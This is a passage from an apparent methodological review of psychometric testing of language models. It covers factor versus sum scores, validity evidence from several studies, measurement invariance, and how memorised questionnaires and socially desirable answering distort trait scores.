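where r₁₂ is the correlation between items 1 and 2, and so on. The true correlations are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.225. In a panel of 25 independent models, each estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.20. Suppose the panel gives r₁₂ = 0.30, r₁₃ = 0.30 and r₂₃ = 0.10, all of which are within one standard error of the truth. The estimated loadings are then 0.95, 0.32 and 0.32.

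The first item, which is really the weakest, now gets 27 times the weight of either of the others. The researcher would calculate a squared determinacy of 0.90 and think the factor score is excellent, but its actual reliability is 0.18. The sum score has a reliability of 0.43 regardless of the panel's results. The researcher would overestimate that too, with an omega of 0.57, but by much less.

In roughly two panels out of five, at least one of the three correlations would be negative by chance. If exactly one is negative, the formula gives a negative squared loading, which is impossible. This problem is less likely with longer scales because each loading depends on many correlations. But related models reduce the effective size of the panel, so 56 models may provide no more information than 25 independent ones.

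Response bias creates a second problem, which testing more language models would not solve. On a balanced scale, the sum score cancels the bias only because forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items have equal total weight. In the earlier ten-item example, with five items reverse-keyed, the bias had nine times the variance of the trait. The factor in a one-factor model would therefore represent the bias, with positive loadings for items keyed in one direction and negative loadings for the others, even after recoding.

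The resulting factor score would have a squared determinacy of about 0.89 but contain no information about the trait, while the sum score has a reliability of 0.50. Negative loadings on items that the researcher has already recoded are a clear sign of this problem. If the bias is smaller than the trait, the weights may be only somewhat unequal, which makes the problem harder to notice. With 60 per cent of the weight on forward-keyed items and 40 per cent on reverse-keyed ones, a fifth of the bias remains in the score. The researcher can add a bias factor to the model, or average opposite-keyed items in pairs before estimating any weights, but both require estimating more from a small panel than a plain mean does.

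Sum scores are also easier to extend to new models. Anyone can give a new model the questionnaire and compare its mean with published ones. To compute a comparable factor score, they would need the original weights and each item's original mean and standard deviation. Refitting the factor model with the new language model included would change the scores of all the earlier language models.

Weights from a large human sample would be stable but, like item parameters estimated from people, may not suit language models.

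### Using the scores in a later regression

Researchers often compute trait scores in order to relate them to something else, such as behaviour or model size. The three factor-score methods then give different slopes. Suppose that one standard deviation more caution goes with half a standard deviation more cautious behaviour, and the researcher measures caution with the three weak items. In a second analysis, caution is the outcome, and one standard deviation more in model size goes with half a standard deviation more caution. With correct loadings and many respondents, the expected slopes are as follows:

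| Score for caution | Caution as predictor (true slope 0.50) | Caution as outcome (true slope 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Bartlett | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Correlation-preserving | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Error makes Bartlett scores vary too much, which flattens the slope when they are the predictor. When they are the outcome, the errors average out and the slope is right. Regression scores are already shrunk, so they give the right slope as a predictor but flatten it as an outcome. McNeish and Wolf therefore repeat Skrondal and Laake's (2001) recommendation to use regression scores for predictors and Bartlett scores for outcomes. Regression scores for several correlated predictors should come from one joint factor model.

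The correlation between score and behaviour is 0.33 with every method, because multiplying a score by a constant doesn't change its correlations. Choosing the right factor score corrects the slope, but the correlation must be corrected separately.

Croon's correction, published in 2002, repairs the variances and covariances of the scores before the regression. It has three steps:

1. Multiply each item's weight in the score by its loading and add up the results. This total shows how much the score changes when the factor changes by one unit.
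2. Divide the covariance between the score and the other variable by this total. If the other variable is also a score, divide by its total as well.
3. Subtract the error variance from the variance of the score, and divide what is left by the square of the total.

The correction works for any set of weights, including equal ones. The loadings of the three caution items add up to 0.40 + 0.45 + 0.50 = 1.35. The sum score has a variance of 4.21, of which 2.3875 is error, and a covariance of 0.675 with the behaviour. The corrected covariance is 0.675 / 1.35 = 0.50, and the corrected variance is (4.21 − 2.3875) / 1.35² = 1.00. The slope is therefore 0.50 / 1.00 = 0.50, which is correct.

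A corrected sum score recovers the same slope as a well-chosen factor score, so McNeish and Wolf go too far when they rule out sum scores for such analyses as "a proxy of a proxy". Both methods depend on estimated loadings, so neither is safe when the loadings come from 25 models. The ordinary standard error of the slope also leaves out the uncertainty in the loadings. A bootstrap over model families can include it if the researcher repeats every step, from the factor model to the final regression, for each resample.

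The alternative is to estimate the factor model and the regression in one structural equation model, without computing any scores. McNeish and Wolf note that this tends to give the least biased results when the sample is large and the whole model is correct. But a mistake in one part of the model affects the others. If caution predicts a single behavioural measure, that measure enters the equations like another caution item, so the behaviour helps to define the trait that is supposed to predict it. Corrected two-step methods perform almost as well and are more stable in small samples.

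McNeish and Wolf also compared the methods on their ability tests by testing whether pupils at two schools differed in speed. The standardised difference was 0.28 with sum scores (p = 0.02), 0.26 with corrected Bartlett scores (p = 0.07) and 0.34 with the one-step model (p = 0.09). These estimates are nearly the same. McNeish and Wolf present this as a case in which the scoring method changed the conclusion, but it does so only for a researcher who treats 0.05 as a sharp boundary.

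### A rule for choosing

The default for a panel of language models should be the sum score, computed separately for each group of items that measures one trait. A factor score is worth using only if it meets all of these conditions:

- **The possible gain matters.** The researcher should compare omega with ρ². A gain from 0.70 to 0.75 reduces the standard error of a score only from 0.55 to 0.50 standard deviations, so anything smaller is rarely worth the extra complexity.
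- **Dropping weak items would not achieve the same gain**, or would leave out an important part of the trait.
- **There are several hundred independent respondents**, and the weights also work on respondents who played no part in estimating them. Studies with personas can sometimes meet this condition, but panels of models cannot.
- **The factor is not response bias.** The recoded items should all have positive loadings, and the model should include a bias factor if the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items form separate groups.

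If the factor score passes, the researcher should choose a scoring method based on how the score will be used. Regression scores suit analyses where the trait is a predictor, and they also give the best guess at one respondent's level. Bartlett scores suit analyses where the trait is the outcome, or comparisons with a fixed standard when the scale is strong enough to keep their errors small. McDonald's scores suit descriptions of how several traits correlate. The researcher should publish the weights with the item means and standard deviations so that others can score new models the same way.

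When ρ² is below 0.50, two equally good sets of factor values can correlate negatively. In that case, researchers should not publish weighted or summed scores for individual models, and should use the scale only to compare groups or study relations across many respondents.

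## Testing whether the answers form the trait the scale names

Sum scores and factor scores both summarise what a scale's items have in common, but neither shows that the common part is the trait in the scale's name. Ten items about caution might share a tendency to agree, or a preference for respectable answers. Psychologists check for the trait in four steps:

1. Experts read the items and judge whether they cover the trait and apply to the respondents.
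2. The researcher runs a factor analysis to see whether the items group as the theory of the trait says they should.
3. If the scale was written for people, the researcher checks whether each item has the same relation to the trait in language models as in people. This property is called measurement invariance.
4. The researcher correlates the scores with other scales. They should correlate strongly with a second scale for the same trait (convergent evidence) and weakly with scales for different traits (discriminant evidence).

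Few studies of language models go through all four steps, and their results conflict. The most favourable ones come from the fourth.

### Eighteen models and two inventories

Serapio-García and colleagues gave each of 18 models two Big Five inventories, one with 300 items and one with 44 (*A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, December 2025). As convergent evidence, they required the two scales for the same trait to correlate at 0.60 or higher on average. As discriminant evidence, they required that correlation to exceed the correlations with other traits by at least 0.40 on average, ignoring minus signs. The table gives the averages for six of the models.

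| Model | Same trait | Different traits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 62B (no instruction tuning) | 0.05 | 0.29 | −0.24 |

All six models without instruction tuning (training that teaches a model to follow requests) failed. Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, seven met both requirements in the study's detailed table, but its summary table lists two of those seven, Llama 2-Chat 70B and GPT-4o mini, as just below the required gap.

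The gap between the correlation for scales of the same trait and the correlation for scales of unrelated traits is more informative than the first correlation alone. Suppose that each score has a variance of 0.45, of which 0.30 comes from the trait, 0.10 from an effect of the prompt that raises every scale alike, and 0.05 from error. Two scales for the same trait then correlate (0.30 + 0.10) / 0.45 = 0.89, and scales for unrelated traits correlate 0.10 / 0.45 = 0.22. The gap, 0.67, is the share of the variance that comes from the trait alone. By this reasoning, about half of the variance in GPT-4o's scores was specific to the trait. Traits correlate somewhat even in people, so the true share may be higher.

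PaLM 62B's results show the risk of relying on one reliability coefficient. Its omega was above 0.99 for all five traits, but its alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67, and its scores on one inventory hardly predicted its scores on the other. Something other than the Big Five traits made its answers vary together.

Serapio-García and colleagues also compared the scores with 11 scales for related attributes, such as aggression, mood and creativity. In people, conscientiousness correlates with valuing achievement, conformity and security. For Flan-PaLM 540B, these correlations were 0.74, 0.73 and 0.59. The larger instruction-tuned models generally did best on these comparisons too, though not for every trait.

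All of this evidence comes from questionnaires, so the researchers added a writing task. They had one model from each of four families write social media posts as characters with a specified level of a trait, such as "extremely talkative". A separate program estimated personality from the posts, and its estimates correlated 0.67 on average with the questionnaire scores, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. But for each character, the model read the same description before both tasks. The correlation shows that these models follow a description consistently across tasks, which matters to anyone designing a chatbot character, but not that the questionnaire would predict how they write without a description.

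### What the personas put in

The main comparison of the two inventories used milder descriptions. The researchers took 50 short biographies from a set of dialogues, with details such as a favourite food or a job in an animal shelter. They combined each with five instructions and five answer formats to make 1,250 profiles, and used the same profiles for every questionnaire. The biographies don't name any trait, so if a character who works with animals scores high on agreeableness, either the model has inferred this from the biography or the score reflects the instruction and answer format. Serapio-García and colleagues say the scores were robust across instructions and formats, which suggests that the biographies mostly determined them.

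The study therefore supports the conclusion that the larger instruction-tuned models portray characters who differ from each other consistently, and that these differences carry over from one questionnaire to another. It limits this claim to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations". The study calculated each correlation within one model, so none shows that the inventory can distinguish GPT-4o from Mixtral.

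The 1,250 profiles are also far from independent, since 25 of them share each biography. If profiles with the same biography correlated at 0.5, for example, the effective sample size would be about 96. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.90 would be roughly 0.85 to 0.93, instead of 0.89 to 0.91. The wider interval hardly affects the conclusion for the best models, but it matters for those with a gap close to 0.40.

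Convergence between two Big Five inventories is also a fairly easy test for a language model to pass. One inventory describes the respondent as talkative, and the other describes similar behaviour in different words. A model that understands both statements and stays in character will answer them alike. Serapio-García and colleagues similarly suggest that the abilities behind language understanding also help models emulate personality.

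### Whether the items make sense for a model

Researchers usually check the content of the items first because statistics cannot fix an item that does not apply to the respondent. Experts should judge separately whether each item reflects the trait as the researcher defines it and whether it could be true or false of the respondent. "I like to go to parties" reflects extraversion, and it could be true or false of a model playing a student but not of a chatbot with no persona.

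In *Personality Without Persons?*, the study of 244 models, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues assessed five candidate Big Five inventories and then gave the best one to the models. Items adapted for language models could reach sufficient content validity, but the original items, written for people, did not. This is a serious problem for the many studies that used the original items on models without a persona.

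An adapted inventory is a new test, so averages and factor loadings from human samples no longer apply to it. The new wording can also make the items measure something other than the intended trait. For example, an item about being depressed might become one about focusing on negative aspects, which could measure pessimism, or thoroughness in a model that reviews computer code. Experts should therefore rate the adapted items from scratch.

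Content experts also need to agree with each other. Plisiecki and colleagues had three psychology students rate 300 questionnaire items on several properties. On a coefficient where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, agreement was 0.73 for how socially desirable an item was, but only 0.10 for how much it depended on human circumstances. Content experts have to make a judgment close to the second one when the questionnaire is for a language model. A researcher who asks them whether an item "applies to AI" without defining what that means may get ratings that are mostly noise.

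Whether a scale measures the trait it names depends partly on how the trait is defined. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with six defining characteristics of personality and found that the answers fully met none of them. If this is right, researchers can use "agreeableness" as a label for a pattern of answers, but not in its human sense.

### When several traits become one

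Zierahn and colleagues found that scores on four of the five traits correlated at 0.92 or higher across the 244 models, effectively forming a single trait. Any two of the four share about 85 per cent or more of their variance, so reporting them separately adds very little.

A tendency that affects answers on all the scales could produce this. Suppose that each of two scales has a variance of 0.05 from its own trait and 0.60 from a shared preference for answers that sound good. Their error-free scores would correlate 0.60 / 0.65 = 0.92 even if the traits were unrelated. Zierahn and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation when they compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The comparisons suggested that the additional training shifts scores towards socially desirable traits.

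Their other main result, that differences between models account for 3 per cent of the variance in scores, is ambiguous. If the figure describes single answers, and the rest of the variance is independent noise, the mean of 60 answers would still have a reliability of 60 × 0.03 / (1 + 59 × 0.03) = 0.65. If it describes finished trait scores, their reliability is 0.03 and the inventory is useless for ranking models. The collapse of the four traits is damaging under either reading, because even a reliable score would not measure the trait it names.

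Plisiecki and colleagues found a similar pattern across a much wider range of tests. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, emotions, thinking styles, values and well-being, presenting each item in a separate request without a persona. They reduced each questionnaire to one score and calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. It accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance, compared with 12.0 per cent for the second component. Of the 45 scores, 32 correlated with it, positively or negatively, at more than 0.50.

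Instead of scoring each questionnaire as a test manual would, the researchers weighted its items by their loadings on the largest factor in the models' own answers. If the same response habit is the largest factor in most questionnaires, most of the 45 scores will reflect that habit and therefore correlate. Conventional trait scores might correlate less. The study also has no human sample analysed in the same way, so 47.1 per cent can't be compared with a figure for people.

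The researchers call the component the "Pinocchio dimension", because they think it partly reflects how readily a model claims to have experiences. They offer three kinds of evidence:

- **The meaning of the items.** Items related to bodily symptoms and distress tended to correlate positively with the component. The relation was weak, with meaning explaining about 7 per cent of the differences between 1,324 items.
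- **A change of role.** When the researchers asked the models to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less on many items. A score that gave those items more weight correlated 0.86 with the component. However, both numbers come from the same set of neutral answers, and a score that combines many items from the battery might correlate highly with its main component anyway.
- **Human ratings.** Items that raters thought described an inner life correlated more positively with the component, and socially desirable items more negatively. Both relations remained when the researchers analysed all six rated properties together, and desirability had the larger effect.

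The ratings are the strongest of this evidence because the raters didn't know the hypothesis or see the models' answers. Still, the six properties together explained only 22.1 per cent of the differences between items. The ratings also can't be used to detect a habit of agreeing with everything, since that would shift the correlations of all items in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues' work on response bias gives good reason to suspect such a habit. A model's position on the component is best read as a mixture of claiming experiences, avoiding flattering answers and perhaps agreeing in general.

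Models from the same developer can score far apart on the component, so it doesn't simply separate one developer from another. GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score of all, −10.34, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.42. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52.

### Whether the items group as they should

Correlations between finished scales can look good while many items behave badly, so the second step of the procedure goes down to the items. An exploratory factor analysis lets each item load on any factor. A confirmatory one fixes in advance which items belong to which factor, and then measures how well that model reproduces the correlations in the data. Two common measures of fit use χ², a statistic that grows with the misfit, and the degrees of freedom, df:

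CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

The subscript 0 marks a baseline model in which no items are related, and N is the number of respondents. Suppose 100 respondents answer ten items. A one-factor model has 35 degrees of freedom and the baseline has 45. If χ² is 70 for the one-factor model and 395 for the baseline, the CFI is 1 − 35/350 = 0.90 and the RMSEA is √[35 / (35 × 99)] = 0.10. The usual standards are a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06, so this model fails both.

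Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a 60-item Big Five inventory to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, each playing 100 personas. In people, the items form five clear blocks, one for each trait, and forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items load in opposite directions. No model's answers reproduced the five blocks, and only GPT-4's showed some separation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. The table gives averages over the five traits when the models could see their earlier answers, alongside human figures from earlier research.

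| Respondents | Alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three narrower factors per trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

Llama 2 had the highest alpha and the worst one-factor fit. Sühr and colleagues rightly conclude that an acceptable alpha isn't evidence of good measurement when the factor model it relies on doesn't fit the answers.

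However, GPT-4's one-factor fit was about as good as that of people, who also fell short of the standard. The seemingly much stronger contrast in the last column is odd, because a model with three correlated factors includes the one-factor model as a special case and so should not fit noticeably worse. The drops in fit for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 suggest that the researchers did not let the three factors correlate, or that the estimation failed. The missing blocks are better evidence against the human structure than this column is. The researchers also counted unusable answers as 3, and 100 personas are few for 60 items.

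Without personas, the models' answers varied too little for factor analysis unless Sühr and colleagues set the first answer themselves. Even then, the five blocks did not appear. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared three GPT models with 365 people on a 60-item inventory of six traits and a 42-item scale of dark traits such as sadism. To try to create variation, the researchers ran the same prompt about 400 times per model at randomly chosen temperatures.

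GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. The other two models' answers to the dark-trait scale correlated too weakly to contain factors. On the six-trait inventory, the confirmatory analysis for GPT-3.5 produced impossible correlations above 1, and the analysis for GPT-4 did not reach a solution. Human data fitted only moderately well, with a CFI of 0.75, but the items mostly grouped as expected in an exploratory analysis.

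Peereboom and colleagues suggest that the traits may not exist in language models. Their design supports this only weakly because the respondents were repeated runs, and the runs of a model with a strong and stable level of honesty would not differ in honesty. The study does show that averages can look meaningful without any usable structure behind them, since a researcher could still calculate a sadism score from these answers and compare it with the human one.

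### Comparing models with people

A statement such as "this model is more agreeable than the average person" needs measurement invariance. For one item, the factor model with an intercept is

x = τ + λf + e

where τ is the expected answer of a respondent with an average level of the trait, and λ, f and e are the loading, the factor and the remainder as before. Researchers test a series of increasingly strict conditions:

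| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Saying that the scale has a similar structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings λ | Comparing how the trait relates to other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts τ | Comparing average trait levels |
| Strict | Also the variances of e | Attributing differences in the spread of answers to the trait |

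*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) notes that ratings on a few ordered options usually require a scalar test based on thresholds, like those in the graded response model. It adds that a collapsed factor structure is a strong sign that even configural invariance may fail, but is not a formal test. Sühr and colleagues and Peereboom and colleagues never reached a formal test, because the intended model has to fit each group before anyone can compare its loadings.

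*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) describes invariance as necessary for valid comparisons between populations, but invariance isn't sufficient. Suppose models have the same trait levels as people but choose answers half a point higher regardless of the item's content. On a scale with ten forward-keyed items and equal loadings, all ten intercepts rise by 0.5. The test can't distinguish this from a real difference in the trait, so the scale passes and the models appear to have more of the trait. On a balanced scale, the intercepts of the reverse-keyed items fall by 0.5 after recoding, and the test detects the bias. A formal invariance test is therefore most useful on a scale with items keyed in both directions.

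To replace survey participants, models need to match more than people's average answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer 68 workplace questions using the profiles of real Lithuanian employees, and compared the results with answers from 263 employees. They combined six kinds of similarity, including correlations, reliability and factor structure, into one score. The best model scored 0.81. A purely statistical method, fitted to the answers of other employees, scored 0.82, and the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. A researcher planning a new survey wouldn't have the real answers needed to fit the statistical method or to check the simulated answers.

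The models usually got the direction of relations right, but they used less of the rating scale than people did. The standard deviation within each respondent was 0.79 for the models and 1.19 for people. The simulated data also showed significant effects that the human data didn't on four of seven paths where one attitude might affect another through a third.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also show how easily a structure can look human by chance. Tucker's φ, a common index of the similarity between two sets of loadings a and b, is

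φ = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

The congruence coefficient φ can be high simply because all the loadings are positive. Suppose four items have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in people and 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in models. The order is reversed, yet φ is 1.64 / 1.74 = 0.94, just below the usual threshold for equivalence. To account for this, researchers can shuffle the items many times and compare the observed φ with the values that mismatched items produce. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, 10 of the 37 models had φ values no better than those from mismatched items.

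### High loadings from a random first answer

Some studies skip these comparisons and treat meeting fixed cutoffs as proof. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, gave four older models 13 statements about product recommendations on Amazon, covering usefulness, ease of use and intention to buy. They took loadings above 0.50 and alphas above 0.70 as signs of convergent validity. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 met both cutoffs on all three scales, but Llama 2 did not.

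The models' answers barely varied between runs, so Li and colleagues introduced variation. In each of 500 runs per model, they picked one statement at random and assigned it a random answer from 1 to 7. The model then answered the other statements one at a time, with all the earlier answers in view. The runs therefore differed mainly in their random starting point, the order of the statements, and how the model responded to the earlier statements and answers.

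Suppose, for example, that a model picks its first answer at random from 1 to 7, which gives that answer a variance of 4. Each later answer moves by half a point for each point of the first answer and has its own noise with a variance of 0.5. The first answer then contributes 0.5² × 4 = 1.0 to the variance of each later answer, so any two later answers correlate 1.0 / 1.5 = 0.67. The loadings are √0.67 = 0.82, and alpha for five items is 0.91. Both are far above the cutoffs, though the model has no attitude to product recommendations.

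If the earlier answers affect answers to similar statements more than answers to dissimilar ones, the items will also form separate groups and pass a discriminant test, as they did in the study. Passing shows that the models recognised which statements are alike, which is reasonable to test in a study of psychological reasoning, but it doesn't validate scores for the models' own attitudes.

The comparison with 248 human participants also supports the models' validity less than Li and colleagues concluded. They counted the models as externally valid because usefulness and ease of use both predicted the intention to buy, as in people. But ease of use was a much stronger predictor in people (0.65, compared with 0.22 for usefulness), while usefulness was the stronger predictor in all four models. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.30 for ease of use and 0.46 for usefulness. Someone using GPT-4o's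 answers to decide what to improve on a shopping site would have wrongly put usefulness ahead of ease of use.

### How much depends on the personas

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from who the respondents were. Biographies create differences between respondents, and a good model keeps those differences consistent from one questionnaire to the next. Models without a persona resemble each other much more, so response habits and a preference for desirable answers make up a larger share of the remaining differences. The favourable study by Serapio-García and colleagues concerns the characters that a model plays, while the unfavourable one by Zierahn and colleagues concerns differences between models, so both can be right.

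Personas can't fully explain the difference in results, because Sühr and colleagues used personas from Serapio-García and colleagues' study and still failed to find the five traits. The two groups tested different models and inventories, and bad items are harder to notice in a mean of 60 items per trait than in a mean of 12. Their tests also differed, as Serapio-García and colleagues did not use factor analysis as a formal check. They argued that duplicated personas don't provide the random variation factor analysis needs, and that the analysis was unnecessary when the other evidence for the averaged scores was good. The first reason is sound, but it also counts against treating the 1,250 profiles as independent in the other analyses. The second is less convincing, since averaging the items of a scale assumes that they belong together.

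The exploratory factor analysis that they reported "with great caution" is less favourable than their main results. Over 72 per cent of items loaded on the intended factor in Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, but fewer than 45 per cent did in Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, which met both of their requirements for the scales. The factor scores for extraversion correlated with the ordinary extraversion scores at only 0.41 in GPT-4o and 0.19 in Llama 2-Chat 70B. The item-level results of the favourable and unfavourable studies are therefore more alike than the studies' titles suggest.

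The audit by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also used personas. Its results were mostly unfavourable because it applied a higher standard, which was whether the models' answers reproduced the spread and correlations of real people's answers. A model can play consistent characters without meeting that standard.

The evidence supports using Big Five scores to check whether a capable model is playing an assigned character, but it is mostly against using them to compare models in their default state. The collapse of four traits means that a difference between two models' agreeableness scores can't be taken as a difference in agreeableness. It doesn't prove that models have no agreeableness, because training may have pushed them all to a similar level. The most useful next study would give the same adapted, balanced items to a large panel of models, with and without personas, and run the same four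 steps on both sets of answers. If the traits separated only with personas, the respondents would be the cause of the collapse. If the traits separated in neither case, the items or the theory would be at fault.

### Factor analysis with few, related models

When 25 models answer 240 items, 28,680 correlations have to be estimated from 25 rows of data. Contreras had a panel of this size. The five factors reappeared in separate halves of the runs, but a strict confirmatory model fit poorly, with a CFI of 0.53. More runs of the same models would not add rows, so such factors are best treated as a description of those 25 models.

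Even when scores are unrelated, one component will account for more of the variance than the others by chance. With 45 unrelated scores from 50 independent models, the largest component would account for about 8 per cent. If the 50 models were so closely related that they carried only as much information as 20 independent ones, the figure would be about 13 per cent. Plisiecki and colleagues found 47.1 per cent, which is too far above both figures to be explained by the size of the panel. Their third component, at 6.8 per cent, is much less certain. Researchers can check their own data with parallel analysis, which generates random data of the same size and keeps only the factors larger than those in the random data. To allow for related models, they should also repeat the analysis on samples of whole model families.

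Estimating correlations between scales takes fewer models than analyzing items. Even if each of the 49 families in Zierahn and colleagues' panel counted only once, an ordinary correlation of 0.92 would have a confidence interval of about 0.86 to 0.95, so the scales would still clearly overlap heavily. With 50 independent models, a researcher could also distinguish a convergent correlation of 0.90 (interval about 0.83 to 0.94) from a discriminant correlation of 0.30 (about 0.02 to 0.53).

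A researcher with a small panel should therefore start by correlating scale scores from four questionnaires: two balanced ones for the trait, one for a different but equally desirable trait, and one that measures nothing. The last could be the questionnaire about the meaningless word "gavagai" that Plisiecki and colleagues included among their 45. If caution scores correlate as strongly with gavagai scores as with scores on a second caution scale, there is no reason to factor-analyze the items.

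## Checking for memorised questionnaires and flattering answers

A model can answer consistently because it recognises what an item measures and which answer people approve of. It may agree that it "has a forgiving nature" and disagree that it "starts quarrels with others", regardless of how it responds when a user insults it. Balanced keying, in which agreeing raises the trait score on half the items and lowers it on the rest, cancels a bias towards agreeing or disagreeing with every item. It doesn't cancel a bias towards approved answers, because the approved answer also switches between agreeing and disagreeing.

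### Why more probes do not help

Let θ be the model's trait level, s the amount by which recognition moves its answers towards the approved end, and e the noise. On a five-point scale, for a trait that people approve of,

forward-keyed item: x = θ + s + e

reverse-keyed item: x = 6 − θ − s + e

The half-difference formula removes response bias, but it now gives θ + s instead of θ. If θ is 3.2 and s is 1.0, the expected score on a balanced scale is 4.2. If the noise in a single answer has a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error of the score is 0.22 with 20 probes and 0.02 with 2,000. The extra probes narrow the interval around 4.2 but don't move it closer to 3.2. New wordings help only if they reduce s by making the item harder to recognise.

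If s differs between models, the ranking can be wrong too. A second model with a trait level of 3.6 and an s of 0.3 would score 3.9, below the first model's 4.2, although it has more of the trait.

### What models know about published questionnaires

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four published questionnaires: the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI-44), the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40), a moral foundations questionnaire and a short measure of dark traits. The table gives averages over all four. The last three rows also give approximate guessing levels for a five-point Big Five scale.

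| Task | What the model received | All models | GPT-5 | Comparison level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an item | Questionnaire name and item number | Similarity 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 for a definition of the trait |
| Fill in a missing keyword | The rest of the item | 39% correct | 79% | No clear baseline |
| Name the trait | The item and a list of traits | F1 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Score each answer option | The item, trait and options | Error 0.44 points | 0.01 | 1.60 |
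| Choose the answer that earns a target score | The item, trait, options and target | Error 0.45 points | 0.10 | 1.73 |

Similarity measures how close two texts are in meaning. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of all correct labels that the model finds. Both have a maximum of 1.

Only the first task tests memory without showing the model any part of the item. The average model's attempts were no closer to the real items than a definition of the trait would be, so most models may have been inventing plausible items. GPT-5's much better results are good evidence that it had memorised items, especially on the BFI-44, where its similarity was 0.67 and it recovered 84 per cent of the keywords.

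The keyword task is harder to interpret because a reader can often guess the missing word from the rest of the item. For example, one PVQ-40 item about wanting to be rich also mentions money and expensive things. Even a model at the 10th percentile recovered 41 per cent of that questionnaire's keywords. A better test would mix in newly written items. If a model recovered, say, 45 per cent of the published keywords and 40 per cent of the new ones, memory could explain only a small part of its success.

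A model can do the last three tasks just by understanding the item. A psychologist who had never seen the BFI-44 could name the trait behind "is talkative" and pick the answer that gives a high score. These three tasks therefore mostly measure comprehension, although Han and colleagues count all five as evidence of contamination, meaning that the questionnaires were in the training data. When scoring the options, Llama 3.1 405B had an average error of 2.29 points, which is worse than guessing. Reversing every score on a five-point scale would give an error of 2.4, so the model may have listed many of the scores backwards.

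GPT-5 chose the right answer for every target on the BFI-44, so the questionnaire would not prevent it from producing any profile it aimed for. Han and colleagues did not test whether models use this ability when they answer normally, and they leave that question to future research.

### Questionnaires against replies to everyday queries

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, looked for the same traits in replies to ordinary users. They tested eight open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. The replies came from Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real queries from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five prepared replies.

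In an earlier study, 681 people rated how closely these replies matched their own thinking and completed short questionnaires. A reply counted as expressing a trait or value if its ratings correlated at least 0.30 with people's scores on that trait or value. Song and colleagues calculated the probability that each model would give each reply, then averaged the log probabilities of the replies expressing each trait or value.

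Questionnaires and reply probabilities ranked a model's traits and values differently. Rankings from the PVQ-40 and a 21-item version correlated at 0.74, and those from the BFI-44 and a ten-item version at 0.77. Rankings from the reply probabilities correlated at only 0.31 with those from the PVQ-40 and 0.26 with those from the BFI-44.

The researchers then asked whether items for the same trait or value received similar scores within a model. They used η², the share of the variation in item scores that lies between traits:

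η² = variation between the trait means / total variation of the item scores

Suppose a model scores 5 and 4 on two agreeableness items and 2 and 1 on two neuroticism items. The overall mean is 3, so the squared deviations sum to 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10. The trait means are 4.5 and 1.5. Replacing each item score with its trait mean gives a sum of 4 × 1.5² = 9, so η² is 9/10 = 0.90.

| Scores | η² | Level expected by chance |
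|---|---|---|
| PVQ-40 answers | 0.526 | 0.231 |
| BFI-44 answers | 0.492 | 0.093 |
| Reply probabilities, values | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Reply probabilities, Big Five | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The labels therefore explain about half of the variation in questionnaire answers, or roughly 40 per cent after allowing for chance, and none of the variation in reply probabilities. A high η² does not mean that a scale can distinguish one model from another, because a model that scores high on four desirable traits and low on neuroticism will have a high η² even if every other model does the same.

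Song and colleagues attribute the questionnaire result to the wording of the items, which often names the trait. When they asked models whether an item measured a given trait or value, the models' average F1 was 0.69 to 0.83 for the four questionnaires and 0.09 for the replies. They then rewrote all 84 items of the PVQ-40 and BFI-44 to make what each item measures less obvious. For instance, "Is talkative" became an item about keeping a conversation going after others have run out of things to say.

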